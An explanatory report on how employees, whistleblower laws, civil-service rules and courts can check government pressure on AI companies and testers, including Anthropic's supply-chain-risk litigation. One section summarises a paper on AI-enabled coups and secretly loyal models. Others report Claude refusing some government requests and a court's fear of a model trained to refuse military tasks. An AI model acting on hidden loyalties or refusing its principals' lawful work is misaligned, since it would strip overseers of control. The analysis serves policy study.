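Employees also know things that outsiders don't, so they can explain to a court or a reporter what a model does and whether a safeguard works. Under OpenAI's contract, some of its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help the government use the models, so they might notice a forbidden use before anyone else at the company.

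### What weakens it

Leaving can be very expensive. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become theirs in stages, commonly over four years. Someone with a grant worth $4 million who leaves after one year would typically forfeit $3 million. Coxon left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, but many of his colleagues may not be willing to do that. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public give staff a further reason to wait, because they may be able to afford to resign once they can sell their shares.

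Owning shares probably also discourages employees from organising, because they profit from their company's government work. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries. Layoffs have made more of these workers interested in unions but have also weakened their position. Current and former Google employees told Fortune that cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had reduced the influence employees had in 2018.

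Secrecy makes it hard for employees to find out what they might object to. Most of Google's staff cannot see what the Pentagon does with Gemini on a classified network. The few who have clearances could commit a crime by telling their colleagues. The government also grants and can withdraw clearances, so an engineer whose job requires one depends on the government he might want to criticise.

Immigration status is another constraint. An employee on an American H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. Even if she could easily get a new job, she may not want to take that risk for a petition. Signatures could therefore underrepresent foreign staff in the United States, though the published counts don't record nationality.

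### If AI does the work

Employees who refuse to work on a project can stop it only if the company needs them. Suppose 200 people at a company could do a project that needs 50. At least 151 would have to refuse before the company had too few people. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only five people, at least 196 would have to refuse. Union supporters at Google DeepMind told Steinhorn that they want to organise now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

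The companies' own figures suggest that this is already happening to some extent. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also estimated, using its own models, that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies have a commercial interest in making their models look useful, and outsiders haven't checked these figures.

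Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, but that AI systems could do those jobs, allowing a leader to ignore anyone who refused. They worry most about systems that are loyal to one person, openly or secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable models.

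A coup is far more extreme than a dispute over a contract or a release date, but employees would lose influence over both for the same reason. One objection is that writing code is only part of the work. People still supervise the research that Claude leads, and more than half of the longer tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. If five people must approve an AI system's work, each of them has more power to stop a project than any one of the original 50 did.

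AI systems might also refuse, as Claude has done with some government requests. But the company that trains a model decides what it will refuse, so a government could press the company to change it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies and governments agree on rules for how models should behave, and let independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. Those checks would still depend on people willing to report a problem, but a few at each company would be enough, whereas a strike needs hundreds.

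## What protects an official or employee who refuses?

American law protects a permanent civil servant fairly well if he reports that an order is illegal or dangerous, and it gives some protection to a company employee who does the same. It gives very little protection to someone who refuses a lawful order because he thinks it is a mistake. The table illustrates these limits with three invented cases. It assumes that both evaluators are permanent civil servants at CAISSI and that the company employee works in California.

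| Case | Main law | What the person must show | Who hears the complaint | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator told to withhold a report | Whistleblower Protection Act | A reasonable belief that withholding it breaks a law, abuses authority or creates a serious danger | Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | About eight months to a first decision, or years with appeals |
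| Evaluator told to change a finding | The same Act's rule on refusing orders | That obeying would break a law, rule or regulation | The same two bodies | The same |
| Company safety employee told to approve an early release | California's SB 53 and its general labour law | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | A state court | Often more than a year, though a judge can issue a temporary order sooner |

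### An evaluator told to withhold a report

Suppose an evaluator at a federal agency finds that a model can help amateurs break into hospital networks, and her director tells her not to publish her report. Superiors normally decide what an agency publishes, so the order is probably lawful. Federal employees generally have to obey first and complain afterwards, unless obeying would be illegal or dangerous. If she posts the report on the agency's website anyway, she risks dismissal for insubordination.

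A federal employee who refuses to suppress technical information has a better chance of protection if she also reports the suppression. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A 2012 amendment extended this protection to employees who disclose efforts to suppress or distort technical information, but only if they reasonably believe those efforts break a law or cause one of the other harms.

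The danger is the hardest part to show. The board that hears these cases considers how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A working attack on equipment that hospitals use today would probably qualify. A 1% chance that the model would someday help cause a blackout could matter more to the public, but the board might find it too speculative.

The Act can even protect an employee who goes to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The agency fired him in 2006 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's own rules could not remove his protection. An instruction from CAISI's director could not remove an employee's protection either. But evaluators also handle classified findings and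 companies' trade secrets, which other laws restrict, so they would be much safer going to an inspector general than to a reporter.

If the agency punishes the evaluator, she can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees. If the office has not resolved her complaint after 120 days, she can take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment, for example by showing that the official responsible knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. The agency then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

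The board's judges aim to decide cases within about 120 days, but appeals can take much longer, and MacLean waited nine years. From 2017 to 2022, and again for about six months in 2025, the full board had too few members to decide any appeals.

The Act does not cover the NSA or other intelligence agencies. Separate rules protect their staff when they report problems to an inspector general or to Congress, but those staff cannot take a reprisal case to the MSPB. If the government moves more frontier testing from CAISI to the NSA, fewer evaluators will be able to appeal to the MSPB.

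### An evaluator told to change a finding

Suppose instead that the director tells an evaluator to change a model's reported success rate at cyberattacks from 40% to 10%. Knowingly putting a false figure in a federal report can be a crime, and the Whistleblower Protection Act protects officials who refuse an order that would require them to break a "law, rule, or regulation".

The Act used to protect only refusals to break a statute. Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, refused an order because he thought obeying it would break federal contracting regulations. He lost in 2016, when a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover refusals to break regulations. Congress extended it to cover rules and regulations the next year.

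A director is more likely to ask for something subtler, such as moving the 40% figure to an appendix or calling the risk "moderate". This could mislead readers without breaking any law that the evaluator can name. Refusing is also riskier than reporting, because an employee who reports needs only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, while one who refuses an order is protected only if obeying it would actually break the law. An evaluator who refuses after misreading the law may therefore have no protection.

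Agencies' scientific integrity policies cover some of these subtler cases. A 2010 White House memo told agencies that their public affairs officers must never ask scientists to alter findings. In May 2025 an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science" told agencies to return to the policies they had before President Biden took office. It also put a political appointee at each agency in charge of alleged violations, so an evaluator with a complaint about one appointee may have to take it to another. However, the evaluator could cite the order's requirement that agencies be open about uncertainty.

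These policies have had little force against senior officials. In September 2019 President Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) contradicted him. NOAA, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department, then criticised the forecasters in an unsigned statement. An independent panel found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of the agency.

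Staff whose main job is to investigate and report wrongdoing have to prove that they were punished in retaliation for a report, while other staff only have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden have proposed a bill to end this difference, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. It's unclear whether the harder test would apply to AI evaluators, since they look for flaws in models rather than wrongdoing.

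### Dismissal and Schedule Policy/Career

Permanent civil servants have a second protection, which doesn't depend on whistleblowing. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can dismiss them only if doing so promotes "the efficiency of the service", for example because of misconduct or poor work. The agency must normally give them 30 days' notice and a chance to reply, and they can appeal to the MSPB.

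On 16 July 2025, the Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*, the department gave her no notice or chance to respond, cited only the president's constitutional powers, and acknowledged that her performance was not the reason. Judge Jesse Furman ruled on 26 October 2026 that the dismissal was unlawful.

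Townhall's *Federal Judge Rules That DOJ Unlawfully Fired James Comey's Daughter* (2026) explains that Furman did not need to decide whether Comey was right to suspect political retaliation. This helps employees, because an official's motive is usually hard to prove. But Comey waited 15 months for the ruling, which gave her about five months' back pay, up to the day she started another job. Lorrain's *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has appealed.

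Officials in Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career staff who influence policy, have much less protection. The category replaces the "Schedule F" of Trump's first term. On 3 June 2026 Trump moved close to 8,000 positions into it (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, estimates that the change could eventually affect about 50,000 positions (Fedweek, *Order Formally Launches Schedule Policy/Career, Adds Category of Appointees*).

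According to OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* (2026), agencies can dismiss these employees without notice or a chance to respond, and the employees can't appeal the decision to move their position into the schedule. Agencies still may not punish them for reporting wrongdoing, but their own agency enforces that ban instead of the Office of Special Counsel. An official who accuses the agency's leaders of reprisal therefore has to rely on the same agency for a remedy.

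The change does not appear to have reached AI evaluators. The list of positions in the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) has only four job descriptions from NIST, all for policy advisers, and does not name CAISI. Several people can share a job description, so one of these advisers may have worked at CAISI. The list also includes export policy analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

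More positions could follow. Agencies have to review their staff at least once a year, and by August they had begun advertising jobs that were in the new category or planned for it, according to an analysis described in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026). An evaluator who only measures what a model can do seems unlikely to qualify, but one who also recommends whether to restrict it could arguably count as "policy-advocating".

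The government argues that a president can't carry out the programme voters elected him to deliver if officials who obstruct it are almost impossible to remove. The Federal Register's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025) contends that strong job protection lets career staff put their own political preferences first. The June order adds that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct. OPM points out that the Department of Health and Human Services, with about 90,000 employees, removed only 16 permanent staff for poor performance in three years. It also stresses that agencies must still hire on merit and may not demand loyalty pledges.

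The figure of 16 leaves out people who resigned before their managers could remove them, but it still suggests that dismissal for poor work is very rare. The Brazilian survey also gives the government some support, because officials who thought they were easy to dismiss were less willing to commit sabotage. But neither point justifies letting agencies judge complaints against themselves. The government could make it quicker to dismiss weak performers and still let the Office of Special Counsel investigate reprisals.

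### Directors and temporary experts

Agencies often fill senior posts with political appointees, whom they can remove at any time without giving a reason. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally excludes these appointees, so a director in such a post may have little choice but to comply or leave. A director with a career post in the Senior Executive Service would be safer, although the agency could still transfer them. The Office of Personnel Management also keeps those career posts out of Schedule Policy/Career.

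New permanent staff have little protection from dismissal. They usually serve a trial period of one or two years, during which they generally can't appeal. The Department of Commerce's *Employment in the Excepted Service* (2017) sets this period at two years for jobs outside the normal competitive system. Under an executive order of April 2025, most new employees lose their jobs at the end of the period unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. Collin Burns had been CAISI's director for only four days, so he would have had few rights even in a permanent post.

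An agency can also remove temporary experts by letting their contracts run out. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers many of them, but it is harder to prove that an agency declined to renew a contract because of a report the expert made a year earlier. An AI testing unit may rely on short contracts to attract people from industry, so some of its most knowledgeable staff could be the easiest to remove.

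### A company employee told to approve an early release

Suppose White House officials want a new model ready for a summit, and a company's executives tell its safety lead to approve the release two weeks before the cyber tests finish. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

AI company employees' contracts can restrict what they say after leaving. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

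California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the act does not protect them if they go to the press. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports.

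California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety lead qualifies, but an engineer who notices the same problem while training the model may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company committed in its framework to finishing cyber tests before release, the early release would break the law, and the safety lead could report it without showing a catastrophic danger. If the framework allows managers to waive the tests, she would have to show that danger. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so executives who expect political pressure could loosen it in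 advance.

SB 53 protects an employee's reports but not her refusals. If she declines to approve a model, she has to rely on California's general labour law, which protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break a statute or regulation. She could sue in state court under either law. Once she shows that her report or refusal contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

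No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower rules appears to have become public. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. SB 53 was already in force, but it probably would not have helped her, because harm to children from a consumer product, though serious, is not necessarily a catastrophic risk.

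New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section of its own. But the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees and contractors who report, or refuse to take part in, something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. A safety lead in New York who refuses to take part in a release might therefore have a claim even if the release is legal, which California's law would not clearly give her. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws. The bill could remove SB 53's protections, though perhaps not those in general employment law.

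The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the employer has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report. Whoever receives the report normally has three months to respond, after which the employee can go public if nobody has taken appropriate action. A safety lead in Paris could use these rules, but one in San Francisco would have trouble enforcing them against an American employer. The rules don't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, although British law protects workers who report dangers or legal breaches.

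The US has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. Employees of federal contractors, which include most of the leading developers, can complain to an agency's inspector general if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger related to a federal contract. Senator Gary Peters has asked the Senate to take up a bill expanding contractors' protections, according to the Congressional Record. But an employee who reports the dangers of a public release ordered to please the White House may not be protected, because the release may have nothing to do with a contract.

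The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. They could tell Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. They would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days.

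Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Disagreeing with a lawful decision

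None of these laws would clearly help an evaluator who thinks a 30-day review is too short, or a safety lead who thinks her company is taking a foolish but legal risk. The Whistleblower Protection Act expressly excludes disagreements about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the kinds of wrongdoing it lists. Without a limit like this, officials could sue whenever they were overruled on policy, and elected leaders would find it much harder to govern.

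The limit is harder to defend when a new technology creates risks before anyone has written rules for them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Laws that protect reports of danger partly address this complaint, but employees still have to persuade a judge that the danger is specific enough.

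The AI laws also mostly protect people who want more caution. An Anthropic engineer might have believed that taking Mythos offline in June was dangerous because trusted organisations were using it to fix software flaws. SB 53 would not have protected the engineer for saying so, since it covers dangers from a developer's actions, not from a government order to withdraw a model.

Agencies can give staff a way to disagree while leaving decisions to leaders. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" on a technical question. A panel reviews it and a senior official has to answer in writing, so the commission's leaders can't later claim that nobody warned them. The commission's policy forbids retaliation. An AI evaluator who thought a finding was misleadingly mild could use a similar procedure even if nobody had broken a law.

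## Can courts and legislatures stop improper pressure?

American courts can cancel an unlawful order against an AI company, and in August 2026 one did. But they usually work too slowly to affect the release of a particular model, and they can do little about a request that the company accepts. Congress could pass a law protecting the government's testers, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

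The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, and those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted 13. Most of the checks in the table take much longer.

| Check | Speed | Access to facts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit against an ordinary agency decision | 17 days to a temporary order and 171 to a final ruling in Anthropic's California case | Good, because the agency has to produce the records behind its decision | Cancel the decision and forbid officials to enforce it |
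| Suit under the 2018 supply-chain law | 200 days to a ruling in Anthropic's Washington case | Similar, but judges defer more on military risk | Cancel the designation |
| Suit against an export-control order | No known case about an AI model | Poor | Stop the order only if it breaks the Constitution or a very clear legal limit |
| Congressional inquiry | Weeks for a hearing, possibly years for a disputed subpoena | Good if a committee's majority wants the facts | Publicise, change budgets, pass laws |
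| Inspector general | Usually months | Good inside a department, poor inside the White House | Recommend changes |

### When does a request become a threat?

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but the First Amendment forbids them from threatening it to suppress speech. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission mentioned in the notices that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them. The commission said it was only giving advice, since it had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court looked at how the notices worked in practice and found a system of unlawful censorship.

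In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the case could proceed. A plaintiff must show that an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

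OpenAI would have had trouble meeting this test over GPT-5.6. The recent order against Anthropic made a threat easy to imagine, but no published account includes officials mentioning a penalty to OpenAI. The company would also have had to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and it isn't settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. An official who wants a dangerous hacking tool kept off the market can say he is regulating what a product does. The company would have a much stronger case if an official told it to delete a blog post about AI risks.

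Customers and researchers who lose access to a model are in a weaker position to sue than the company. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an injunction, because they could not show that the government was likely to cause them further harm. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and some had started before the officials got involved. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages, so a customer who sued would probably have met the same objection. That leaves the company as the main possible plaintiff, but a company that has just decided to cooperate is unlikely to sue.

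Even a plaintiff who wins may get no money. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Vullo was a state official, and suing federal officials personally is harder still, because in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for First Amendment retaliation.

These cases also don't protect CAISSI when the White House tells it not to publish a report, because the centre isn't a private speaker. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs.

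### Two laws and two lawsuits

Anthropic had stronger grounds to sue over its designation as a supply-chain risk, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a formal penalty and attacked the company's views in the same post. It filed two suits on 9 March 2026, since he had relied on two laws.

The older law, passed in 2010, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and barred other courts from hearing them. The suit over the 2010 law went to a district court in California.

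### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

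Lin's ruling on retaliation relied heavily on the Pentagon's own documents. The Pentagon justified the designation with a memo that Emil Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. By August the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin thought this was inconsistent with Hegseth's earlier threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and with the talks that continued after the designation.

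The lawsuit also made the government narrow its claims. Hegseth had posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Before Lin's first ruling, Justice Department lawyers told her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That statement may have mattered as much as the ruling to a contractor with mostly civilian customers.

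The government appealed the March order, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief for its other case. Lin's injunction became permanent after the August ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that nothing further had happened in the California case. Lin's decision does not affect the designation under the 2018 law, so Anthropic needed to win in Washington as well.

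### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that a later win could not repair, but thought it was mostly financial. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, they gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The designation therefore stayed in force for all 200 days of the case. By the end, the Pentagon had, by its own account, moved most of its classified work off Claude, so even a win would have come too late to save much of that business.

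On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that under the 2018 law Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic had argued that the word implied bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. Katsas replied that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why, and accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

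He reasoned that because Anthropic had insisted on limits in its contract and knew how to train limits into Claude, it might train a future Claude to enforce the contract. A defence system that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage", in words quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called the possibility of such failures "deeply sobering".

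The two courts read the facts differently. Lin noted that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. One refusal of a government request occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve it. Still, no test can cover every situation in a war, so a buyer could reasonably worry about an unexpected refusal.

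That worry also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which could train a model to refuse military tasks too. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic were together enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The justification then depends largely on why the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic and not its competitors.

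### Was it retaliation?

The majority answered that Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On this view, Anthropic lost the business because it would not accept "all lawful uses", and its public calls for AI regulation made no difference. That is a plausible explanation for the decision to stop buying Claude, but it is harder to square with the memo, which listed the company's dealings with the press as part of the risk.

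National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes how the majority distinguished the two laws. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" can explain why the courts disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about motive, because Hegseth made both designations in the same week and for much the same reasons. But Lin was also judging the wider measures, including the ban on unrelated business with contractors. A buyer that wants a contract term has no obvious need for such a ban, so it looks more like punishment.

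Anthropic also complained that it had no chance to respond before the designation. The 2018 law lets an agency postpone that chance when national security is urgently at stake, and the majority thought the Pentagon had given the company a fair hearing afterwards. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reconsidered and confirmed its decision on 3 June, which led Anthropic to file a second petition. A hearing after the penalty protects a company less because the official who hears the objection has already announced his view, as Hegseth had when he called the decision "final" in a February post.

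Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

Her warning applies to nearly every frontier developer, since all the main ones train their models to refuse some requests. But the 2018 law also requires the agency head to find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If courts enforced this strictly, the Pentagon would usually have to explain why it couldn't just buy from someone else. In this case, it could say that buying elsewhere would not have removed Claude from its contractors' software.

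### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company argued that the majority had stretched the law to cover almost any contractor, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions on due process, and that it ignored evidence of retaliation. The majority had treated the skipped steps as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning could greatly weaken the requirement, because an official who is certain enough of his decision would never need to listen first.

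The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, especially as full-court rehearings are rare. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat.

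### Why export-control orders are harder to challenge

Anthropic is not known to have sued over the June order that took Fable and Mythos offline. It would have had a weaker case, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

Under the exemption, sections 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706 of the APA do not apply to the export order. Section 553 requires agencies to announce new rules and invite comments, sections 554 to 557 govern formal hearings, and section 558 limits penalties and licence decisions. Sections 701 to 706 let courts review an agency's decision and cancel it if it is "arbitrary" or unlawful. Anthropic won in California partly because Lin found the designation arbitrary and in breach of section 558. Anthropic could not have used either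 argument against the export order.

A company can still bring two kinds of claim, that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency has plainly exceeded its powers. For the second kind, the company must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist, failed to show this in the D.C. Circuit in 2022. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims of the second kind to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

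Anthropic's best argument would have been that using Fable over the internet is not an export. The department's earlier opinions on cloud software support this. But the government could have answered that the law doesn't clearly forbid a broader reading. A court might have let the order stand even if it thought the government had the weaker argument.

Anthropic could have challenged the order on constitutional grounds, arguing that 90 minutes' warning was unfair or that the order was further retaliation. But courts allow the government to act first and hear objections later in an emergency, and officials said this was one. Anthropic would have needed internal government documents to prove retaliation, and the government could have tried to keep them secret on security grounds.

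Even a strong case might have come too late. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and got a temporary order as fast as it did in California, the court would have acted on 29 June, the day before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur, and Lutnick's threat to bring the controls back might have persuaded them to hear this one. A ruling months later could have protected the next model, but it would not have restored access to Fable any sooner.

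### Would an independent body be safer?

Some politicians want an AI regulator outside the president's direct control. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Congress has traditionally protected bodies like this by letting the president remove their leaders only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

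*Trump v. Slaughter* put this protection in doubt. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. That September the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. It also agreed to consider whether courts can reinstate a dismissed official. At the hearing in December 2025, most justices seemed to side with the president.

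If the president can dismiss such officials at will, a law giving AI commissioners fixed terms would not stop him from replacing one who published an unwelcome finding. The Court suggested in another case in 2025 that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception.

Congress can protect an agency's work without protecting its head's job. The Energy Information Administration, which publishes the government's energy statistics, is part of the Energy Department, and the president can dismiss its head. But by law, the head can publish its statistical and forecasting reports without any other official approving their substance. Under a similar rule, CAISSI's director could have published test results in June without permission from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The White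 House could still have fired the director, but it would have had to do so publicly, which is harder than blocking publication with a phone call.

Such a rule would need an exception for classified findings and companies' trade secrets. Officials could abuse the exception by classifying findings that embarrassed them, so Congress might also require the centre to give the full report to certain committees.

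### What Congress has done

In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to establish the centre's predecessor, or a similar body at NIST, in law, but neither bill passed. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre on his own, but the centre might still be unable to publish unless Congress also specified what it must release and by when.

Congress's questions in August about the missing reports have had no visible effect, and no reply appears to be public. In November, the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre. It said instead that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. That report may be useful, but it will come from the president's own advisers, including David Sacks, who opposed heavy testing.

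An individual member of Congress can write a letter, which officials are free to ignore, while a committee can order them to testify or hand over documents. The majority party usually controls that power, and its members may not want to embarrass a president from their own party. Officials can also resist a subpoena for years. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

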